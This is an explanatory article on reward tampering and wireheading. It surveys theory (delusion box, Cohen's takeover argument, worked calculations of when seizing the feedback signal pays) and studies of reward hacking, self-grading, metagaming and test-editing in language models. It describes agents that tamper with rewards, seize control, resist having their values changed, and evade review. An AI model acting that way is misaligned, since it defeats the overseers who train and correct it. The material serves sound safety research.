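In the version with input tampering, the scoring program counts the diamonds in its latest picture of the goal area, which covers only four tiles. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the picture, and the fake stays in the same part of the picture as the agent moves. The agent gets the most feedback by collecting four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without needing to move the real diamond.

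A *causal influence diagram* helps to show where such incentives can arise. It represents the agent's actions as squares, its feedback as diamonds and everything else as circles, with an arrow wherever one thing can affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of feedback only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from an action to the feedback. Between them, the two versions of the grid contain these chains:

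- action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → feedback
- action → values of rocks and diamonds → feedback
- action → relation between the world and the picture → picture → feedback

The designer wants the agent to raise its feedback only by moving the rocks and diamonds. Changing the values is function tampering, and changing how the picture relates to the world is input tampering. An incentive is possible only if the corresponding chain is present, and even then it may be absent, for example because the scoring already gives the maximum in every state. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent *may* have a reason to tamper. They also describe designs that remove the unwanted chains.

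The diagram doesn't determine what counts as tampering, though. In the grid, the agent can step on a value tile as it can on any other square. Doing so is tampering only because the designer treats the tile as part of the reward function and assumes the agent will leave it alone.

Input tampering, unlike function tampering, can hide information the agent needs in order to act. If the robot steers by the same camera that is used to score it, a photograph over the lens hides the furniture as well as the dirt, and the robot may lose later feedback because it can't see where it is going. This deterrent disappears if the scoring program has its own camera, so a designer who adds one to make the scoring more independent may make tampering more attractive.

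### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study what an agent would do with complete control over its input. They place a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. The box runs a program that the agent supplies, and can replace any observation before it reaches the agent. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

They consider four ideal agents modelled on AIXI, which differ only in what they maximise:

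| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Sum of feedback between 0 and 1 over a sliding window | Sets its feedback to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal once, as early as possible, judged from its observations | Feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Number of observations it predicts correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
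| Knowledge-seeking | How much it will know about its environment at a later time | Avoids constant use of the box |

The agents don't know at the outset that the box exists. Suppose the reward agent assigns probability P to its existence and expects an average feedback of q without using it. Using the box gives an expected feedback of at least P per step. Leaving it alone gives at most Pq + (1 − P), assuming that honest behaviour would earn the maximum of 1 if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − q), if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds for q = 0.5 and about 91 per cent for q = 0.9, so it is higher for an agent that already does well.

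The goal-seeking agent may try to use the box even when it thinks the box is unlikely to exist. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box can produce a convincing success in three steps and the honest route takes ten, the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to keep observing the real world, because it can't learn anything about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that such an agent may be the most suitable basis for artificial general intelligence. However, it would be poor at a job such as cleaning, because it values only information.

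The reward agent needs to overwrite only its feedback, so it can still see and reason about everything around it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations of the world with invented ones, so they can no longer see what is around them.

This matters once something can harm the agent. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, and introduce a *survival agent*, which scores 1 for each step on which its program is still the original. They compare it with the reward agent in a simplified case, where the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and makes the box deliver feedback of 0.

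An intact reward agent sets the box to deliver 1 at every step. Once the simpleton has replaced it, the feedback is 0. The agent's return over its window is therefore the number of steps on which its program is intact, which is what the survival agent maximises. Since the two agents have the same window, their optimal behaviour is the same. The task the feedback was meant to encourage no longer affects the sum.

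Ring and Orseau prove the match only for optimal agents in this special case, and expect learning agents to approach it. The match requires feedback to be lower after replacement than it is with the box. If the box kept delivering 1 after the replacement, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced. The zero point also matters, as it did for the agents that Martin and colleagues studied. If feedback ranged from −1 to 0 and the simpleton still received 0, an intact agent could do no better than a replaced one and would have no reason to protect itself.

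The goal-seeking agent faces a harder choice, because it may need to watch for threats and can't while the box hides the world from it. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then delude itself.

### The argument that advanced agents intervene

Ring and Orseau give their agents a way to deceive themselves, while Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable agent would look for one. In their thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent must learn from experience what makes the reward go up.

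Two hypotheses fit that experience. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it is the number the camera records. Both predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

The agent could test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the paper, which would refute the distal hypothesis. No test could refute the proximal hypothesis, that reward is whatever the camera sees, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that when people send a large reward to show they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". It then does best by controlling the signal. An article in The Decoder extends the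 argument, subject to several assumptions, to any reinforcement learning agent that can intervene in its own feedback.

Cohen goes through six assumptions in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and the hosts challenge several of them.

Cohen assumes that a very capable agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. For example, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each, can't excel without working out what earns points in each. Critics object that training on reward can produce an agent that does not seek reward. Cohen accepts that an agent may do a narrow task well without reasoning about its goal. But he argues that an agent that has to discover its goal as it works must treat some observation as evidence about that goal, and can then interfere with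 the observation. This reply works best for agents that keep learning from feedback while in use, and doesn't apply to a system that has stopped learning and simply carries out habits.

The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, gathering information when doing so is worthwhile. Capable agents need not do this, and Cohen has designed one that doesn't. He still thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will lead to rational planners unless developers make a special effort to avoid them. This prediction depends on what developers choose to build, and it could turn out to be wrong.

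The agent's behaviour also depends on how plausible it finds the proximal hypothesis to begin with. A chess program would have good reason to dismiss it, because "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory about a planet containing a computer that simulates chess. Cohen agrees that his assumption fails in that case, but he expects it to hold for an agent that works in the physical world, because such an agent needs a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway.

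One of the hosts suggests putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards are not real. Cohen imagines doing this with a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. This hypothesis fits the training just as well and is only slightly more complicated. Cohen leaves open whether many such measures could make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider.

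Even a curious agent will not run the test if doing so means giving up too much reward. If only the next five rewards count, one experiment uses up a large share of them, and Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave as he predicts. An agent with a long future gives up almost nothing by holding up a sheet of paper.

Cohen's fifth assumption is that an agent with enough possible actions probably has some way to secure its reward against all interference, which he takes to mean taking over the world. One host doubts that it would go so far, since a machine capable of that could more easily change a line of its own code. Cohen answers that people would notice and switch it off. An agent that counts reward over a long future would therefore gain little from changing its code unless it also stopped people from reversing the change. It would also have no natural stopping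 point. If more resources could cut the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, say by building a defence against comets, the agent would use them, because the sum includes no penalty for doing so. This explains why an agent would want such control but doesn't establish that it could get it. For that, Cohen relies on the range of actions open to the agent.

Cohen's last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one whenever winning is possible. People might try to restrain the advanced agent with other AI systems. Cohen replies that if those systems meet his earlier assumptions, they too would intervene in their own rewards if they could, so the advanced agent would only need to offer to secure their rewards along with its own. This reply works only if the other systems do meet those assumptions, since systems of a different design might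 refuse the offer.

The other host asks whether the danger comes mainly from the fear of interference, and less from the difference between the box and the camera. Cohen answers that both matter. An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might also seek power, but it would use that power to make the world better, because the magic box is assumed to measure how good the world is. An agent that accepts the proximal hypothesis wants power only to protect the number in front of the camera.

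### How the window affects the decision

Cohen's conclusion depends on the agent counting reward far into the future. A simple calculation shows how far is far enough. Suppose honest work pays r per step. Seizing the signal takes k steps without pay and succeeds with probability p. Success brings R at every remaining step, and failure brings nothing. With n steps left, where n is greater than k, the attempt is worthwhile if

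p(n − k)R > nr

As long as pR is greater than r, this is the same as

n > pkR / (pR − r)

Take r = 1, R = 10 and k = 20. The shortest window in which the agent should make the attempt depends on its chance of success:

| Chance of success | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 41 |
| 0.11 | 221 |
| 0.1 or less | never worthwhile |

Lowering the chance of success, p, from 1 to 0.5 lengthens the window the agent needs for the attempt to be worthwhile by only three steps. Security that often fails therefore makes little difference until the expected gain per step, pR, is close to the feedback per step from honest work. The agent then needs a much longer window, and at p = 0.1 no window is long enough.

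A larger R shortens the window needed to make seizing the feedback worthwhile, but never to 20 steps or fewer, because the preparation would use up all of them. Keeping the window that short therefore gives a designer some protection without knowing how large R might be. Capping the feedback would limit R, but the agent could still gain by seizing the signal if honest work earned less than the cap.

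If the window has a fixed end, the agent should start at once or not at all, as with the investment in better tools. Each step of delay earns 1 but loses an expected pR. If success is certain, the agent no longer has a reason to try once 22 steps remain. An agent with a sliding window of 22 steps never has a reason to try, provided the preparation always takes 20 steps.

That proviso may not hold, because honest work can bring the agent closer to the controls. If k is 10 instead of 20 and success is certain, a 12-step window is long enough. An agent with a 12-step sliding window would ignore a control panel 20 steps away, but would head for it if its cleaning route passed within ten steps of it.

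*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrated something similar with a simulated planner that looked six steps ahead as it searched a maze for a tile that dispensed reward. When a "self-modification" tile came within six steps, the agent abandoned the search and went straight to that tile. From then on, everything it observed carried the maximum reward, and it stopped doing anything useful. The demonstration fits the calculation, but the agent chose its actions by planning, so it isn't evidence that training would produce the same behaviour.

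Discounting gives weaker protection than a strict window because it has no cut-off. Over an endless run with discount factor γ, the attempt is worthwhile if pγ^k R is greater than r. With γ = 0.9, feedback 20 steps away has about 12 per cent of its full weight, so a guaranteed gain of 10 per step is worth about 1.2 per step, slightly more than honest work. The agent therefore makes the attempt, even though its effective horizon is only ten steps and the preparation takes twenty.

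If taking control of the feedback needs no preparation, k is 0 and the condition becomes pR > r. This doesn't depend on the number of steps, so shortening the window doesn't help, as with the parking trick.

The prospect of being caught can change when an agent seizes the feedback signal. Suppose the agent can seize it immediately, but people switch the agent off two steps later and it gets nothing more. With ten steps left, seizing the signal at once returns 20, while eight steps of honest work followed by seizing it returns 28. An agent with a fixed-end window should therefore work honestly until two steps remain, then seize the signal. It has no need to take over the world, since it loses nothing by being switched off when the window ends. An agent with a ten-step sliding window would always plan to seize the signal eight steps later and so never do it, like Lattimore and Hutter's postponing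 agent. With a sliding window of only one or two steps, it would seize the signal immediately.

All of this assumes that honest work yields positive feedback. In a flat so cluttered that r is −1, even trying and failing to take the controls raises the agent's total, because 20 steps at 0 are better than 20 steps at −1.

### Agents that could reward themselves

In an early experiment on trained agents, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018, *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*) added a "drug" to the video game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and becomes harder to steer. The drug gave more reward than an ordinary seed but made the snake grow faster. In the most extreme version, it gave six times as much reward and added eight units of length instead of one. Agents trained with the rewarding drug scored worse than agents trained in a version where it gave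 no reward. The agents trained with the rewarding drug ate slightly more of it than of the seeds, but the difference was not significant.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The drug's reward was built into the game, so the snakes did not tamper with anything. Behzadan and colleagues also derived a sufficient condition for addiction and say that their extreme version met it. But by their formula, the drug's reward would have had to be more than 55 times the seed's to meet it.

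Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave agents direct access to the signal. Developers increasingly use language models to judge their own output during training, so a model's opinion of its work can affect its reward. Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, to do single-digit arithmetic and to summarise news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

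- In the control condition, the model answered and received an external score as its reward.
- In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the self-grading condition, its own grade was the reward.

Each run lasted 500 rounds. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy against reference summaries was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

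The reward caused only part of this. Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation*, the model's average grade minus its average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. Both conditions used the same prompts, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When the grade had no effect, inflation was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic.

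Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because an ambiguous task offers less reward for honest work (a low r in the break-even condition), which makes a guaranteed high grade more attractive early in training. Wu and Tang's results also suggest this, but with only three tasks the explanation remains a hypothesis.

They also prove that self-grading favours manipulation however heavily the agent discounts the future. Suppose a manipulative action is available in every state and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions yield at most h, which is less than 1. Taking an honest action for one step then loses at least 1 − h, and no later gain can make up for this because the manipulating agent already receives the maximum at every step. This is the case in which k is 0 and p is 1. The experiment has the same structure. The model received the grade it gave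 itself as reward in the same round, so a shorter window could not have removed the incentive to manipulate.

Mistral behaved differently on arithmetic. It inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up, but correct answers earned no reward in this condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums, and training on its own grades put no pressure on it to stop answering correctly.

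Whether these models were wireheading depends on how one describes the set-up. Africa and Ting deliberately connected the grade to the reward, and the connection worked as designed. They call the result wireheading because the model set its own grade directly, independently of the quality of its answer. The training method makes high grades more likely whether or not a model knows that its grade is its reward. The grade inflation therefore shows how the incentive affects behaviour, but not that either model was trying to obtain reward.

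Africa and Ting warn that larger models might resist the incentive to inflate their own grades or exploit it more subtly. Disconnecting the grade from the reward reduced inflation in their experiments, but they doubt this would be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model might still give itself high marks to influence whether people trust or deploy it, a possibility their experiments did not test.

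## Does training on reward produce an agent that seeks reward?

Cohen's argument and Ring and Orseau's proofs apply to a trained system only if training produces a policy that pursues feedback. Training a cleaning robot on reward yields a policy that earned a lot of reward in training. The robot may have earned it by pursuing reward, by pursuing clean floors, or through habits that happen to leave floors clean. All three policies may behave identically until the robot has access to the scoring program.

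### What one training step changes

Developers usually train language models on reward with *policy gradient* methods, the family that includes PPO. The policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. One update goes as follows:

1. The network reads the state and gives each action a probability. The agent draws an action according to these probabilities and repeats this until the episode ends.
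2. The training program adds up the feedback and subtracts a baseline, such as the average return of other attempts. Call the result A.
3. For each action the agent took, the program works out which small change to the parameters would make that action more probable in that state.
4. It moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to A, or in the opposite direction if A is negative.

In symbols, the update is

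θ ← θ + α A ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ is the parameters, α is the step size, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ gives the direction in which log π rises fastest.

Suppose the robot's policy has one parameter and wipes a dirty patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, it wipes half the time. If it wipes and A and α are both 1, the gradient is 0.5, so θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of wiping rises to about 0.62. The network's only input is still the camera picture. The training program used the reward to change θ, but the network neither stores nor predicts the reward.

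A larger network could represent reward, though. If it wiped because it had calculated that wiping would earn a point, the same update could strengthen that calculation. The update rule alone therefore doesn't determine whether training will produce a policy that seeks reward.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a trained agent usually does not try to obtain reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He later specified that the essay addresses policy gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment.

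In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that lead to the reward are probably about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. The robot may later learn what the button does, but thoughts about the button have never led to reward, so training has given them no influence over its choices. A robot that understands the button even has a reason not to press it, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and less rubbish would reach the bin.

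Turner also rejects two common reasons for expecting reward optimisers. The first is that some learning algorithms provably converge on the optimal policy. He replies that these proofs require the agent to explore every possibility, which real agents don't do. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for high reward and must therefore select agents that seek it. But if the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects just as strongly as seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it.

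The example of the red object works as long as reward and the goal always occur together. A loophole in the training environment lets the agent get reward without achieving the goal, and each time the agent exploits it, training favours policies that follow the reward over those that follow the designer's intention. Even then, the agent's aim may not be reward, since an agent that wants the tests to pass by any means would also exploit the loophole.

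Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he says he had assumed that agents form their main goals before they know what reward is. Language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He also argues that what people call reward hacking in language models consists almost entirely of unintended solutions to tasks, which don't show that a model values the reward signal itself. A commenter on the essay takes a middle position, that models such as o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

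### Cohen's reply

Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, argues that an agent must pursue reward deliberately to master one unfamiliar video game after another. His opponents suggested that it could do what people do, starting with expectations about what counts as success and revising them for each game. Cohen replies that if reward measures success, learning what causes success and doing it is the same as learning what causes reward and doing it. He expects an agent that has learned this strategy to consider it in other settings and discover that it works there.

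Turner had also pointed out that most people don't wirehead, although he thinks they acquire their values through reinforcement learning. Cohen thinks this would be relevant only if people acquired all their goals that way. He cites sexual attraction as evidence of innate goals, because many people feel it before any experience that could have rewarded it.

In Cohen's view, the wireheading argument does not depend on why an agent pursues reward. One agent may value reward for its own sake, and another may want it because agents that get high reward are kept in use. His theory covers both if they work out where reward comes from and act to get more of it.

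A person who plays a game to win studies what earns points, as a reward maximiser does, but may have no interest in points gained by editing the score file. The two make the same moves until they can edit the file. Success at unfamiliar games therefore shows that an agent can track reward, but doesn't show whether it would still pursue reward that no longer depended on playing well. To close this gap, Cohen needs his separate argument about the box and the camera, which makes further assumptions.

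The writer Gwern has also disputed Turner's claim for a broad range of algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. One reason for doubt is that a network trained on many different tasks may learn how to learn. It could build a model of each new task and plan for that task's reward, even though its training method used no model.

### Planners that might leave the button alone

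Even an agent built to plan does not necessarily plan for reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Byrnes, 2021) describes an agent that cannot use the real scoring rule to evaluate hypothetical plans. Instead, it learns a *value function*, which estimates future reward, and chooses the plans with the highest estimates. A separate process corrects the estimates against the reward that arrives. The agent therefore pursues whatever its value function assigns high value, which may or may not include the reward signal.

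Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which competes with other desires, from a strong one, which is all the agent cares about. He thinks almost everyone has only the weak kind, and he expects his updating process to have a similar effect in machines because it assigns credit to things besides the reward signal.

What gets the credit depends partly on what the agent learned to recognise first. A simple version of the value function shows why:

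v = w1 x1 + w2 x2

Here x1 is 1 when the robot sees a clean patch, and x2 is 1 when it detects its own reward signal. Both weights start at 0. After a reward r, the weight of each feature that is present changes in proportion to the error, r − v. If the robot at first detects only clean patches and each one brings a reward of 1, w1 rises to 1 and the error falls to 0. When the robot later starts to detect the reward signal, w2 stays at 0 because the error is already 0. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*.

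If the robot recognises both clean patches and the signal from the start, and they always occur together, each weight ends at 0.5. The robot would then value a clean patch without the signal as much as the signal without a clean patch. A language model that already knows about reward when training begins is closer to this second case. Byrnes also notes that wireheading is less likely if credit goes mainly to things that slightly precede the reward, because the reward signal then arrives too late to receive much credit.

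Suppose a robot with w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 considers breaking into its scoring program. It predicts that this would lead to a high reward signal and dirty floors, which it rates poorly by its present values. It may also foresee that later updates would change its values until it no longer cared about floors, which is another reason to refuse. Aslanides's simulated planner, by contrast, judged its plans by the reward, so it went straight to the self-modification tile.

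An agent that refuses to wirehead may still be hard to control. Byrnes expects it to sabotage the updating process by default, since any change to its values threatens what it currently wants. Quintin Pope similarly argues in a note to Turner's essay that an agent might seize the reward button to stop anyone from changing its values. An agent that takes the button is therefore not necessarily seeking reward, and seeing whether the agent then presses the button would be more informative.

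### Three policies with the same score

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* introduced the term *reward-on-the-episode seeker* for a model that values reward for its own sake and cares only about reward in the current episode. Of the policies training might produce, this is the closest to a hedonic reward agent with a one-episode window.

A policy that wants the task done can earn the same score in training. So can a policy with goals beyond the episode, which might seek reward now to avoid modification or gain influence later. In principle, the following situations would tell them apart:

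| Situation | Wants the task done | Wants reward on the episode | Has goals beyond the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is available without doing the task | Does the task | Takes the reward | Does whichever serves its later goals |
| The agent is certain that nothing will score it | Does the task | Has no reason to do the task | Pursues its later goals |
| Giving up reward now would bring influence after the episode | Refuses, unless the influence helps with the task | Refuses | Accepts if the influence is worth more |

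These tests are difficult to run on real models, because a model may not believe what the experimenter tells it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simple attempt with checkpoints (versions saved during training) of o3. The prompt directly instructed the model to produce a particular number, but hinted that a different answer would earn reward. A checkpoint from late in training followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the prompt stated that following the hint would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some transcripts, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

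In discussion of these results, one commenter argues that only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would cheat so openly, because a model with longer-term goals would avoid revealing its misalignment. One reply is that such a model might reasonably expect such a small offence not to affect its deployment. It might also have learned to seek reward by habit, without connecting each choice to a distant goal. The experiment shows that the late checkpoint gave the hint more weight than the instruction in these cases, but not what further purpose, if any, the checkpoint had.

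### What models write about their graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming became more common over this training, in tests of both alignment and ability. It also increased where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the rise.

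They compared the last checkpoint from this stage with the released model:

| Test | Share of attempts with metagaming, before and after | Share with misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Log readings that exceed a limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Attempt a programming task with no solution | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Answer questions when a high score would block deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

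Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the released model had better reasons for behaving well in the log test or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

These transcripts are also hard to interpret. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published examples show metagaming at all. A sentence about "reward" could express a goal or repeat a familiar way of talking about AI. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face's servers seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how their evaluation was scored.

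### Changing what a model believes about the grader

A more direct test is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this by training models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. The documents described what different parties prefer but not how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

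Changing a belief about the grader alone would not be enough. A model told that the grader likes a certain style of code might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers option f and another party prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference

R(grader prefers f) − R(other party prefers f)

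measures how strongly the model sides with the grader, where R is the rate at which each copy chooses f. They tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then applied it to four checkpoints of o3, again from before safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints increasingly adopted the trivial coding styles they believed the grader preferred. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the difference stayed flat or changed much less, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

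In another, higher-stakes experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete a programming task.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
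| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A policy that chose actions only to complete the task should have broken the promise in both conditions. The late checkpoint usually kept the promise when it expected the grader to reward honesty, even though this meant failing the task. This behaviour is close to Turner's description of a reward optimiser, but his prediction concerns models that try to influence the reward signal itself, and this model only chose the behaviour it expected the signal to favour.

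The test also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward on the episode from one that wants the grader's approval for some later purpose. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they studied a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not detect. If the method showed no difference in another model, the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

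### How far hacking spreads

Early evidence suggested that training on minor forms of gaming rarely leads to tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a version of Claude on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to game its feedback, then tested whether it would modify its own reward function. According to Turner, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He takes this as support for his view, but a model might refrain from tampering for many reasons, and this model was much less capable than current ones.

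Later work found that hacking can lead to other misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to hack in coding environments from production training. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on overt hacking increases misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. They suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

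MacDiarmid and colleagues partly reduced the effect with *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The rewarded action is the same, but it no longer breaks the instructions. This suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how it interprets the rewarded action.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3's checkpoints and found no such misbehaviour. Successful hacking remained very rare in that part of o3's training, so the results do not contradict MacDiarmid's. They do suggest that a model can reason more about its graders without becoming broadly misaligned.

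Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues found another form of spread in these models. They measured how far each model's choice between two equivalent ways of writing a list followed the grader's supposed preference. Averaged over three opposing parties, this measure rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to edit tests, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something more general than how to edit them, though to very different degrees.

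Teaching a model good principles first doesn't reliably prevent it from learning to hack. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, then rewarded it in hackable coding environments. Without the rules, the same reward training raised the model's hacking rate on one set of impossible programming tasks from 3 to 38 per cent. The models trained on the rules also learned to hack, though they hacked less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in the training.

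In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of these requests and the rule-trained models to 60 per cent, but by step 120 the rates were about the same. The original model also became somewhat more likely to answer harmful requests disguised as computer code, but barely more likely to answer undisguised ones.

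Before giving a harmful answer, the rule-trained models were also more likely to reason that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". Such reasoning preceded 92 per cent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. Reward had produced the behaviour in both, so a model's stated reasons may not reveal what training has taught it to do.

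## Myopia as a flaw and as a safeguard

An agent that seeks reward has a reason to do something only if it pays within the stretch of time that counts. A designer can shorten this stretch so that long schemes gain the agent nothing, but the agent then has no reason to avoid harm that comes later either. People call both effects *myopia*, and they use the word in three senses:

- The agent has a short window, and feedback beyond it has no weight at all.
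- The agent discounts heavily, so later feedback has some weight, but little.
- The training program gives an action no credit or blame for feedback that arrives after it.

A short window and heavy discounting are part of an agent's objective, while withholding credit is part of its training and may still produce a policy that behaves in far-sighted ways. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of language models, which learn to predict one fragment of text at a time but write coherent paragraphs.

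### A cost that arrives too late

Suppose the cleaning robot can flood the floor. Flooding lifts the dirt from three patches at once, for feedback of 3, but four steps later the boards swell and the robot loses 10 points bumping over them. If it doesn't flood the floor, the robot gets 0. Both windows below include the present step.

| How later feedback counts | Gain now | Weighted loss later | Total | Result |
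|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step window | 3 | 0 | 3 | floods |
| Five-step window | 3 | −10 | −7 | refuses |
| Discounting, γ = 0.7 | 3 | −2.4 | 0.6 | floods |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | 3 | −6.6 | −3.6 | refuses |
| Training without credit for later feedback | 3 | 0 | 3 | flooding becomes more likely |

A short window and heavy discounting lead to the same choice here, but they differ when the later loss is larger. With a three-step window, the robot would flood the floor even if the later loss were 10,000, whereas with γ = 0.7 it refuses once the loss exceeds about 12.5. Heavy discounting therefore gives some protection against very large delayed losses, but for the same reason it protects less well against tampering than a short window does.

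The robot with the short window may know that the boards will swell. Suppose its window slides and it floods the floor at each of 100 steps. By step 100 it has gained 300 points and lost 960, with the last four losses still to arrive. Each loss enters the window before it arrives, but by then the flood that caused it has already happened and the robot can't prevent the loss. If the robot had a fixed-end window of 100 steps instead, it would flood only in the last four steps, for a gain of 12.

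Training without credit for later feedback also means that when the boards swell, the loss counts against whatever the robot is doing at that moment. If it happens to be wiping, the update makes wiping less likely, unless the program's baseline already accounts for swollen boards.

A somewhat longer window doesn't always help. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the maximum, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. This would happen if the feedback were 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other. The two-step agent compares −9 on the first path with 9 on the second, so it takes the second.

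### A window that ends at a door

The case for myopia as a safeguard is that an agent that ignores feedback after its window ends has no reason to tamper with that feedback if tampering would take longer than the window. A designer relying on this has to estimate how long tampering would take.

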